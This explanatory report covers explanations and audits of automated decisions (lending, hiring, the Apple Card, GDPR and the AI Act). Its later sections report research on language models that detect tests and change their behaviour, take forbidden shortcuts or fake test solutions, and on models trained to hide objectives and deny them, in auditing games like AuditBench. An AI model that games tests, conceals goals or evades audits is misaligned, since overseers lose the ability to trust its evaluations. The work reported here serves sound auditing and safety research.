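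An audit could give people evidence of unfairness without explaining anything. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Vredenburgh thinks most people in Behm's position, without a lawyer in the family, would not have complained. Similarly, someone who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score may not know that the employer treated the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign.

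Vredenburgh wants institutions to state their main rules and the reasons for them. To help people plan, she would also have institutions share general facts about causes, such as what makes borrowers more likely to repay. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals provide a different kind of explanation.

She gives an example in which the general rule was enough. To find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits, an Australian government algorithm spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. It therefore issued mistaken debt notices to seasonal workers, who earn a lot in some fortnights and nothing in others. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could challenge their notices without an individual explanation.

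A decision can be wrong even when the rule behind it is sound. If a lender's clerk mistypes an applicant's income, the applicant could know every rule in the model and still miss the mistake. She needs to find out which income figure the lender used and whether the right one would have changed the decision. Vredenburgh proposes giving people free access to experts who can help with problems like this, much as a welfare caseworker can tell someone which signature is missing from a form. She adds that an explanation is little use without a way to appeal.

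In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of a decision. They find the most popular versions of this right superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or worse than other policies at providing the same benefits. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision about one person was unjustified, but consider these cases too rare to support a right.

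The rarity of those cases doesn't seem decisive, because an applicant can't tell in advance whether hers is one of them. The effort needed to find out matters more, and for some questions it is very small. A lender can show an applicant the figures it used, correct one of them and run the model again. A general duty to do this is much easier to defend than a duty to explain fully how a neural network produced its output.

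### Justifying the system instead of the decision

Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, think the debate about individual explanations has the wrong focus. They imagine a driver who wakes up paralysed after a wheel came off the car, and finds a report describing the forces and molecules involved. The report may be true, but the driver wants to know why the wheel came off when Ford had serviced the car a month earlier. Similarly, they imagine a tool that shows Facebook users how their news feed would change if they were female or lived in California. The users still wouldn't learn why Facebook chose to rank posts by engagement.

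Gillis and Simons want companies to justify their choices to a regulator that can punish them. A company would have to say what it trained the model to predict, which data and features it used, and why. Gillis and Simons prefer a regulator to the individual because people struggle to understand and act on even simple disclosures, and because bias becomes visible only when someone analyses many decisions together.

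The hospital risk score predicted patients' costs instead of their medical needs. The hospital could have truthfully told a patient that her score was low because the system predicted low costs for her care. She would not have learned from this explanation that cost was the wrong thing to predict, or that using it put Black patients at a disadvantage.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk also wants institutions to justify whole systems, but she wants government officials to do so in public. She worries that counterfactual explanations would give the state more control over people's lives. For example, a child-protection agency might tell parents that its algorithm would let them keep their child if they moved to a new home. The parents would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. The explanation would help them keep their child, but they would depend on an algorithm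 they could not question.

Pamuk also objects to leaving the matter to experts, which applies to audits as much as to technical explanations. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that scores the risk to children whom callers report to the authorities. The county was unusually open about the tool's data and methods, and commissioned outside evaluations. One found no significant racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in the tool's predictions, which staff had reduced by distrusting its recommendations. Pamuk says the county has never publicly justified the trade-offs in the tool's design to the families it affects most. Further audits might resolve some of the factual disagreement, but they can't determine which trade-offs the county should make.

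### From one true reason to the whole system

Pamuk's clearest example of what individual explanations miss is the algorithm the UK government used to predict students' grades after it cancelled A-level exams during the Covid-19 pandemic. The algorithm was an ordinary formula, with no machine learning, that used each school's past grades, each student's rank within the school and earlier exam results. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they had expected, and good students at large state schools had the largest reductions.

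An official could have truthfully told one of these students that a higher rank in her school would have earned her a better grade. That explanation would have encouraged her to work harder, but it would not have revealed that students like her were losing out across the country, which people could see only from the distribution of grades.

The distribution alone did not show who was responsible. According to Pamuk, the public could trace the results to particular choices because the government explained that it aimed to limit grade inflation and keep average grades close to those of past years. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant at the education department both resigned.

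### From a group gap to one person's claim

It is just as hard to reason from a group to an individual. The lender in the running example refuses 550 of 1,000 women, and would refuse only 400 at the men's rate. On that basis, the chance that a particular refused woman lost her loan because of the gap is

(550 − 400) ÷ 550 = 27%

Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not. By this calculation, the gap in refusal rates alone could meet that standard only if the lender refused women at more than twice the rate for men.

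The 27% also depends on what counts as a wrong. It includes women who were refused loans because they carry more debt than men do. In the earlier paired test of this lender, 2.5% of applications were approved only in the man's version. If the same share holds among the 1,000 women, that is 25 of the 550 refusals, or about 4.5%. A court that cared only about direct use of sex would use the 4.5% figure.

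The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). A Georgia court had sentenced Warren McCleskey, a Black man, to death for killing a white police officer. He relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases in the state, which found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white, after allowing for 39 other factors. The Court assumed that the study was sound but ruled against him by five votes to four, because the study did not prove that anyone in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose.

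Nobody could have repeated McCleskey's trial with a Black victim and the same jury, but the lender can change the sex on the refused woman's application and run the model again. If the model then approves her, she has direct evidence about her own case, which no group statistic could have given her. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that algorithms can make discrimination much easier to detect than it is in human decisions, provided the law makes companies keep the necessary records and open them to examination.

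If the decision stays the same, the lender may still have treated her unfairly. The model might infer her sex from other entries in the file, or it might apply a debt rule that puts women at a disadvantage for no good business reason. Checking for either problem requires data on the other applicants.

US employment law links the two kinds of evidence. Vredenburgh points out that the law uses statistical patterns because discrimination is so hard to see in a single case, and that an employer whose results show a troubling pattern has to justify its hiring practice. The pattern does not prove that the employer wronged any particular applicant.

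### Judging a single employer

An auditor can't rerun a human employer's decision, but can send several applications for the same job. In *Reasonable Doubt* (2021), the economists Kline and Walters worked out what so few applications can establish about one employer.

Suppose an auditor applies for a job with four equally good résumés, two with distinctively white names and two with distinctively Black names, and the employer contacts only the two white applicants. This could be discrimination, but it could also be chance. An employer who ignores race and contacts each applicant with 50% probability would produce the same pattern in one of every 16 jobs on average.

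Kline and Walters therefore used the results from all the jobs in an experiment to interpret the results from each one. The frequency of each pattern shows how much discrimination varies between jobs. They found that most jobs barely discriminated, while a few did so heavily. They could then apply Bayes' rule to a single job:

P(discriminates | pattern) = P(pattern | discriminates) × P(discriminates) ÷ P(pattern)

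In one experiment, employers contacted both white applicants and neither Black applicant for some jobs, and in an estimated 85% or more of those cases the employer was discriminating. A regulator who accused the employer in every such case could therefore be wrong up to 15% of the time.

With more applications per job, a regulator can make fewer false accusations. Kline and Walters estimated that about 17% of jobs discriminate by race, and that an experiment with ten applications per job could detect 7 to 10% of these while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2% of the others. Out of 1,000 jobs, 170 would discriminate, and the regulator would catch between 12 and 17 of them. She would also wrongly flag up to about two of the other 830, so at most about one accusation in eight would be false.

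These error rates could be acceptable for deciding whom to investigate, as long as nobody treats the remaining jobs as cleared, because the regulator would miss at least 90% of the jobs where employers discriminate. Even a correct accusation would not show that discrimination caused a particular rejection, because it concerns how the employer treats applicants for that job in general. A real applicant whom the employer rejected may have been less qualified than the person it hired.

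### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019, the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times as high as his wife's. They filed joint tax returns, and she had the better credit score. Other couples, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and his wife, reported similar differences. The complaints soon became an accusation that the card's algorithm discriminated against women.

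The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, which issued the Apple Card, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination. Women and men with similar credit records had generally received similar results.

The bank could also give reasons for its decisions about the people who complained, such as their credit scores, debts, income or missed payments. A person who only has permission to use a spouse's credit card may have a much thinner credit record than the account holder and so may get different terms, though many couples had assumed that spouses who share their finances should get the same ones.

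The Department did criticise how the bank had dealt with its customers, who had struggled to find out why their limits were low and had to wait six months before they could appeal. The bank later dropped the waiting period.

A prompt explanation might have satisfied some of these couples, but it could not have answered the public accusation, because a bank that discriminated could also have pointed to a thin credit record in each case. The Department needed data on other applicants to test that. Its analysis compared people with similar credit records, which can't show whether women have weaker records on average, or why. The finding that the bank had complied with the law was therefore narrower than a finding that women and men had equal access to credit.

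### What the law makes companies disclose

The customers with low limits had little legal right to an explanation. US law requires a lender to explain a refusal, but generally not an offer of less credit that the customer accepts. European law covers more kinds of decision and requires different information.

| Rule | Decisions it covers | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit and some other adverse decisions | The specific main reasons |
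| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Notice that the decision is automated, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the likely consequences |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The same | A general ban on such decisions, with exceptions; under the main exceptions, a human review and a chance to contest the result |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions with significant adverse effects that rely on certain high-risk AI systems | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |

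None of these rules entitles a woman who is refused a loan to see the lender's approval rates for women and men. Laws that require audits deal with those rates separately.

The US notice is the most specific about the individual case, but it can be very short. It must give the lender's actual reasons, though it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice that lists "debt" and "area of residence" could comply without telling the applicant in the running example that $4,000 less debt would have got her the loan. Vredenburgh thinks credit law is right to require reasons for every refusal, even though discrimination law requires them only after evidence of a problem, because one credit decision usually matters more than one employer's decision about a job application.

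The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018, and scholars argued for years about whether it contains a right to explanation. Gillis and Simons concluded it does. They thought the law's phrase "the logic involved" probably meant the logic of the whole model, which would make the European duty broader than the American one. Official guidance told companies to find simple ways to describe the criteria behind a decision, without necessarily disclosing the full algorithm.

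The EU Court of Justice settled much of this argument in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated the customer a poor credit risk. The Court held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

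If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This lets an outside body examine the explanation, but only in the case of the person who asked.

The GDPR duty applies only to decisions "based solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each decision. Under the official guidance, this works only if the employee has the authority and competence to change the outcome. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further and also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. This duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, so a bank can't refer a refused applicant to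 the company that built its model.

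## Can the company or the model mislead an audit or an explanation?

A lender that has to explain a refusal writes the explanation itself, and a lender that discriminates has a reason to write a flattering one. Researchers have produced misleading explanations in experiments, and some found that Facebook's explanations of why people saw particular adverts could be misleading. Even if the law entitles an applicant to an explanation, she also needs a way to tell whether it is true.

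### What one applicant can check

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare someone given an explanation of a single decision with a man whom a bouncer turns away from a club, supposedly for wearing white shoes. The man can confirm that his shoes are white and that he was turned away. But the shoes are the real reason only if the bouncer turns away everyone who wears white shoes, and the man can't check that from one decision.

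Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant in the running example that it refuses everyone with debt of 0.8 or more. Her debt is 0.9 and the lender refused her, so the explanation fits what she knows. It would fit just as well if the lender had made up the rule for her letter. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that nobody can detect a false explanation from a single decision, because some legitimate rule is always consistent with both.

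If the man sees someone else walk in wearing white shoes, he knows that the bouncer's reason was false or incomplete. Le Merrer and Trédan look for "incoherent pairs", two people who match on every feature the company may legitimately use but get different decisions. A model that doesn't use forbidden features such as sex can't produce such a pair, so finding one proves that the model uses them. A model that uses them must produce at least one pair, but to prove that none exists, someone would have to try every possible input.

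This is the paired test again, used to check an explanation. To see how many pairs a tester would need, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on the records of 1,000 German bank customers. They took 50 customers whose records they had not used for training, replaced one or more entries in each file with those of the other 49, and counted how often the credit decision changed:

| Entry changed | Pairs with different decisions | Pairs needed for a 99% chance of finding one |
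|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Sex and personal status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Foreigner or not | 2.27% | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 |

The last column is the smallest n for which 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ reaches 0.99, where p is the share of pairs with different decisions. (Le Merrer and Trédan give higher numbers, from 160 to 2,555, which appear to correspond to 99.9%.)

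They conclude that false explanations are hard to detect in practice. That seems right for customers, since each has one identity and the company can block them after a few suspicious requests. It seems too pessimistic for a regulator who can query the model, since testing a few thousand pairs takes little computing. The more serious limit is that this test, like any paired test, finds only direct use of a forbidden feature. If the law lets lenders use postcodes, the test would miss the effect of the lender's postcode index on an ethnic group.

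### Pooling explanations to check them

Applicants could also send their letters to a campaign group, which could compare them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg worked out how many letters the group would need. Their auditor receives a random sample of cases, each with its decision and explanation, and can't submit her own cases.

They divide the explanation for an applicant x into two parts. The local region, Rₓ, is a set of files that includes hers. The local classifier, gₓ, is a simple rule that is supposed to match the model everywhere in that region. The refused applicant's anchor (income of at most 0.3, debt of at least 0.8 and a postcode index of at most 0) fits this description exactly, with "refuse" as the local classifier. LIME fits more loosely, with a neighbourhood as the region and a weighted sum as the classifier.

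An explanation is accurate if the rule rarely disagrees with the model f inside the region. Its local loss is the share of people there for whom it does:

L(x) = P(gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ is in Rₓ)

The auditor picks a threshold γ above which an explanation counts as bad. The explainability loss is the share of applicants who got a bad one:

L_γ = P(L(x) ≥ γ)

With γ at 10%, an explainability loss of 0.02 means that 2% of applicants received a rule that is wrong for at least a tenth of the people it covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this measure to an average because a few terrible explanations and many mediocre ones can produce the same average.

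The difficulty of estimating the loss depends mainly on the size of the regions. The local mass of an explanation is the share of the population inside its region, and the locality, λ, is the smallest local mass of any explanation the company gives. If the lender's three features follow bell curves, about 6.5% of applicants fall in the refused woman's region, so a sample of 2,000 applicants would contain about 131 from that region. If the lender refused all 131, the rule of three implies that it approves at most about 2.3% of applicants there, and her explanation looks sound.

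The region an explanation covers shrinks quickly as the number of features grows. If an explanation has a condition on each of 20 independent features, and each condition excludes half the population, the region holds (1/2)²⁰ of the population, or about one person in a million. The auditor needs to sample about a million cases to expect one inside the region, and one case is far too few to estimate an error rate.

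Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no clever method of pooling gets around this. Let ε₂ be the error the auditor will tolerate in the explainability loss, ε₁ the relative error she will tolerate in the threshold γ, and ε the larger of the two. For any method she might use, there is some model and some set of explanations for which she gets the wrong answer at least a third of the time if her number of cases is only

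n ≤ c₀ ÷ (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. Since ε is small, the exponent is close to 1, so the number of cases she needs grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. This is true even if every explanation is as simple as an anchor.

They also give a method that works with enough data. The auditor splits her sample in two and uses the second half to check the explanations in the first. Leaving out constants and logarithms, she needs about

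n ≈ 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

If γ and ε₁ are both 0.1, she can tell an explanation that is wrong for 9% of its region from one that is wrong for 11%. The second term is then about 150,000 cases when the smallest region holds 6.5% of the population, and 10 billion when it holds one person in a million.

A company can't always avoid the problem by giving explanations with larger regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a simple dataset of three nested spheres in d dimensions, with the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. For any point on the outer sphere, an explanation that uses a weighted sum either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the population. In 20 dimensions, that share is less than one in a billion. They suspect that explanations of images behave similarly, because a map of the important pixels in one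 photograph gives almost no information about other photographs. They think anchors for tables with few features can be checked.

The lower bound describes the worst case, so an auditor who already knows something about the model may need far fewer cases. The framework also doesn't cover SHAP or other Shapley-value methods, because they provide neither a region nor a local classifier to compare with the model's decisions.

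Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that passing their check is necessary for trust but not sufficient. Suppose a lender refuses men with debt above 0.8 and women with debt above 0.5. It could tell a woman with debt of 0.9 that it refuses everyone above 0.8. This explanation is true of every applicant it covers, so it would pass the check, but she would not learn that women face a stricter limit.

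They conclude that applicants who pool their letters can never guarantee that a company's explanations are sound, and that such a guarantee requires an auditor with more access to the model. Even permission to submit made-up files makes a large difference. The auditor could build 300 files inside the refused woman's region and run them through the model. If the model refused every one, its approval rate for files built that way would be at most about 1%, however rare such files are among real applicants.

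### A company that answers the auditor differently

That auditor relies on the lender to run her files through the model it uses on customers. The lender could instead run them through a second model that treats men and women alike. Her figures would be accurate for that model, but they would not describe the one used on customers. Her confidence interval would not reveal the switch, because it allows only for chance. In 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of a similar deception, programming diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run their pollution controls fully only then.

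One defence is not to announce the audit. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) describes auditors who query a service as ordinary users do. As long as the company can't pick out their requests, they get the same answers as the public. A single violation is enough to disprove a claim, such as a flight-search site's claim to rank flights by price when one results page lists a more expensive flight above a cheaper one. If the auditors find no violations, they can only put a statistical limit on how common violations are, because they can't try every possible search.

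The weakness of disguising an audit as ordinary use is that the company may still recognise it. Hundreds of similar requests from one account look unusual, as do requests with unusual personal profiles. Le Merrer and Trédan found incoherent pairs more often (in about 8% of attempts) when they filled in sex, age and the other entries at random than when they copied them from real customers, but they noted that a company might recognise such artificial profiles.

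Unannounced audits can also get the auditor into legal trouble. Le Merrer and colleagues, who take French law as their main example, warn that auditors without a right to audit risk prosecution whatever they find, and have probably broken the website's terms of service. A court may also reject evidence obtained by submitting real people's résumés without their consent, and a fake loan application could count as fraud.

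A regulator with legal powers can instead draw a random sample of the lender's past decisions, run the same files through the model she audited, and look for differences. If she finds none among 300 decisions, the rule of three implies that at most about 1% of the lender's decisions differ from the audited model's. This assumes that the lender's records are genuine and complete, that it kept the exact inputs, and that it has not updated the model since. The regulator can test the first assumption by asking some customers for their letters, which the lender can no longer alter.

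A company could also pass an audit honestly and replace its model the next day. An auditor can choose her queries to limit how much a later change could affect the result. Suppose she knows that a lender approves everyone whose debt is below some cut-off, and she finds that it approves a file with debt of 0.49 and refuses one with debt of 0.51. Any new cut-off that gives the same two answers must lie between those values. If 0.7% of men and 0.7% of women have debts in that range, the gap between men's and women's approval rates can't change by more than 0.7 percentage points. She can resubmit the two files at any time to check whether the answers have changed.

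This is sometimes called a manipulation-proof audit, but the guarantee holds only if the lender keeps the same type of model. If the lender could switch to any model, the 2,000 recorded answers would constrain its decisions only on those 2,000 files. A large neural network is flexible enough to come close to this case.

Cryptography can guarantee that a decision came from a particular model, whatever the model's type. Le Merrer and Trédan suggested this approach in 2019 as a direction for research on explanations that a company can prove. Before the audit, the lender runs its model file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string, and publishes the string. Changing a single weight would change the string, and there is no known practical way to build a second model that yields the same one. With each decision, the lender supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone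 verify that the hashed model produced the decision from a given input, without seeing its weights.

The published string offers little protection without the proofs, because the lender could commit to one model and run another. The proofs let the auditor and the applicant each confirm that they dealt with the same model. Someone still has to check the proofs, and the lender has to enter the applicant's true figures and follow the model's output. Producing a proof also takes far more computation than running the model, which is probably manageable for a lender with a small credit model but a serious obstacle for a large language model.

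### A model that recognises a test

Even a perfect cryptographic guarantee would not stop a language model from misleading an audit, because the same model with the same weights can behave differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to distinguish tests from real use, and separates this from a tendency to act on it. A model with the ability might behave the same way regardless, better because it expects a grade, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. The company need not have intended any such change, whereas researchers who train models to conceal a behaviour do so deliberately.

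The easiest way to measure a model's awareness of being tested is to count how often it writes, in its reasoning before answering, that the task looks like a test. Li and colleagues cite a rise in this rate from 20% to 80% over the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it does, so Anthropic also looks for signs of awareness in its models' activations. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the system card (the developer's safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often each kind of sign appeared in the company's main behavioural tests. Awareness appeared only in the activations in 6.5% of turns, only in the text in 0.8%, and in both in 0.3%. Another 9.4% were unclear.

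Outsiders without access to a model's activations can ask the model whether a conversation looks like a test. Li and colleagues, some of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models questions about the transcripts, such as whether a conversation served a practical need or measured performance. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

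Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. A model that hid its ability would break that assumption, and they did not test for this. The scores also depend on which conversations are judged. Every judge rated real conversations with one Claude model as the least test-like, and which model produced the real conversations accounted for 11% of the variation in their ratings. These conversations came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic.

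In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had significant evaluation awareness, which it did not always put into words. For Mythos 5.2, released later that year, the company had a judge score each transcript of its automated behavioural audit on a ten-point scale. A score of 6 or more means that signs of awareness inside the model were connected to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

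cheema objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is a good one, because 43% could mean that the model avoided misconduct in nearly half the tests only because it noticed them, or that it made small choices differently and would have behaved well anyway.

### How much awareness changes behaviour

Anthropic had tried to measure the effect in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, by suppressing the activations linked to awareness of being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the finding that the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions from the operator and to assist with misuse, with limited effects on other tests. Anthropic took this as some sign that the model might assist with misuse more often in real conditions than in its tests. But it also thought that suspecting a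 test may be part of how the model recognises a harmful request. In that case, the suppression removed a skill that the model would also use with real people. The suppression may also have left in place much of the awareness that the model did not put into words.

A newer result is more striking but is based on much less work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two Claude models in an environment that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without the line and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used a single environment for this comparison and calls the findings very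 tentative.

In these two cases, models seemed to behave better when they were aware of a test, but OpenAI found the opposite. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in comparable real tasks. All six did worse in the test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and the models wrote that someone was evaluating them in 57.0 to 83.7% of tests and, wrongly, in 4.6 to 23.5% of the real tasks. The real tasks came from anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool, Codex.

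Hsu and Arnesen attribute the gap mainly to what the models thought the test measured. The models succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions planted in the material. In the latter attempts, they presumably mistook the warning for one of those instructions and ignored it.

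Those percentages alone could mislead, because models may guess wrongly on the harder tasks. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being tested made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong objective moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. This may help reconcile their results with peralice's, because the line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour also revealed what the benchmark measured. The evidence covers only six models, and the tests and real tasks are only approximately matched.

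### What a clean result is still worth

By the rule of three, a chatbot that passes 3,000 safety tests without a failure has a failure rate of at most about 0.1%. Now suppose that it recognises a share a of the tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the remaining tests are informative about ordinary use, so the limit becomes

3 ÷ [(1 − a) × 3,000]

If a is 43%, the limit rises to 0.18%. If a is 84%, about the highest rate in OpenAI's tests, it rises to 0.6%. On these assumptions, an auditor could make up for the loss by running two to six times as many tests.

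The calculation assumes that the model recognises dangerous and harmless tests equally often, which is probably too generous. An auditor usually has to give a model an opportunity or an obstacle to find out whether it will misbehave. Infobae reports that OpenAI's list of the clues models notice includes obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. If a model recognises every test for one kind of misconduct, no number of clean results can set an upper limit on how often it would engage in that misconduct in real use.

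A bad result also becomes harder to interpret. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that awareness can make tests overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour, so an auditor can't correct for it by adjusting every score in the same direction. She can reduce the uncertainty by repeating a test with different statements of its purpose, as Hsu and Arnesen did. If the results barely change, awareness of the purpose probably isn't the main cause of them.

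More realistic tests also help, but OpenAI says that a test that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A model can detect even a simulation based on real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly, which is the deployment-record check applied to a language model. An outside auditor needs the company's logs to do this, and the logs may contain few or no examples of the rare failures that worry her most.

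## Which finds hidden behaviour in language models better, outside testing or reading the internals?

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a language model can't tell whether the model has no problems or her methods missed them. Researchers study how much such methods miss by playing auditing games. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, such as favouring one country's interests, and investigators who don't know what the behaviour is try to identify it. Because the first group knows the answer, it can count how often the investigators succeed with different tools. Researchers call the altered model a "model organism", by analogy with the flies and mice that biologists study.

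### The investigators' tools

The simplest tool is conversation. The investigator gives the model instructions, asks it questions and follows up on the answers. If she also controls the format of the text, she can use three other techniques. In prefilling, she writes the first few words of the model's answer and lets it continue. In user sampling, she has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In text completion, she removes the chat format and gives the model raw text to continue. All three may reveal things the model has learned to leave out of its ordinary replies.

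An investigator can also automate this work by having a second language model write many varied prompts for the model under examination. Petri, an auditing program from Anthropic, expands short instructions into long test conversations and scores them for worrying behaviour.

White-box tools analyse the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces for every token (a word or part of a word). A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks each list down into a few active "features", many of which match a recognisable topic. An investigator might notice, for example, that features about government regulation are active when nobody has mentioned it. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. An activation oracle is a separate language model, trained to answer questions about activations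 in plain English.

Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. To make a model more honest, researchers can run it on pairs of honest and dishonest texts and average the difference in its activations h at one layer:

v = average of [h(honest) − h(dishonest)]

While the model writes an answer, they add a multiple of v to its activations at that layer:

h′ = h + αv

The investigator then compares the steered answer with the normal one.

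### A hidden objective, and the training data that reveals it

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models, programs that grade a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams of people investigated the model. Three of them identified the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

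Four attempts are too few to show which tools led to success, and people can't play the same game again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. The agents could talk to the model, use interpretability tools and search its training data. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. The success rate rose to 42% when another program ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. These figures may be too high, because Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents.

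Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to winning. An investigator needs the model's weights to read its activations, and the developer's files to search its training data. If she finds a training document that describes the hidden objective, her success is not evidence that reading the activations would have revealed it.

In one example, an agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent still needed ordinary testing to check this, and confirmed it by asking the model questions.

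### Fifty-six models with something to hide

AuditBench allows a much broader comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, one hidden behaviour each from a set of 14. These include flattering every user, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expect.

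Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the assistant had shown it. At first, the models trained on conversations admitted to the behaviour on about 9% of test prompts, and those trained on documents did so on about 51%.

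They then trained every model not to confess, again in two ways. They trained half the models to imitate evasive answers, and the other half with a method called KTO, which also uses confessions as examples of what not to write. The KTO models afterwards confessed on only 1 to 2% of prompts. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

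The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the model under examination in all 13 settings, and in 12 of them it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times in each setting, for a total of 896 runs per setting.

| Tool added to chat | Type | Success rate |
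|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion with automatically generated prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling with automatically generated prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with automatically generated prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without generated prompts | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri's test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

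With 896 runs, each rate has a margin of error of about 3 points from chance alone. The real uncertainty is larger because the runs cover only 14 behaviours. Chance is still unlikely to explain the gap of more than 22 points between plain chat and the best tool, but the differences between plain chat and the three unautomated techniques are too small to be meaningful.

### Which models the tools worked on

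Success rates differed greatly between kinds of model. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models that had learned to imitate evasive answers, and in 82.6% on those that had learned by KTO. Since the average over all models was 58.0%, the rate on models trained on demonstrations must have been about 31%. The technique gives the model raw text to continue, which is close to how the document-trained models learned their behaviour. Its success may therefore reflect how the researchers planted the behaviour more than the effectiveness of outside testing in general.

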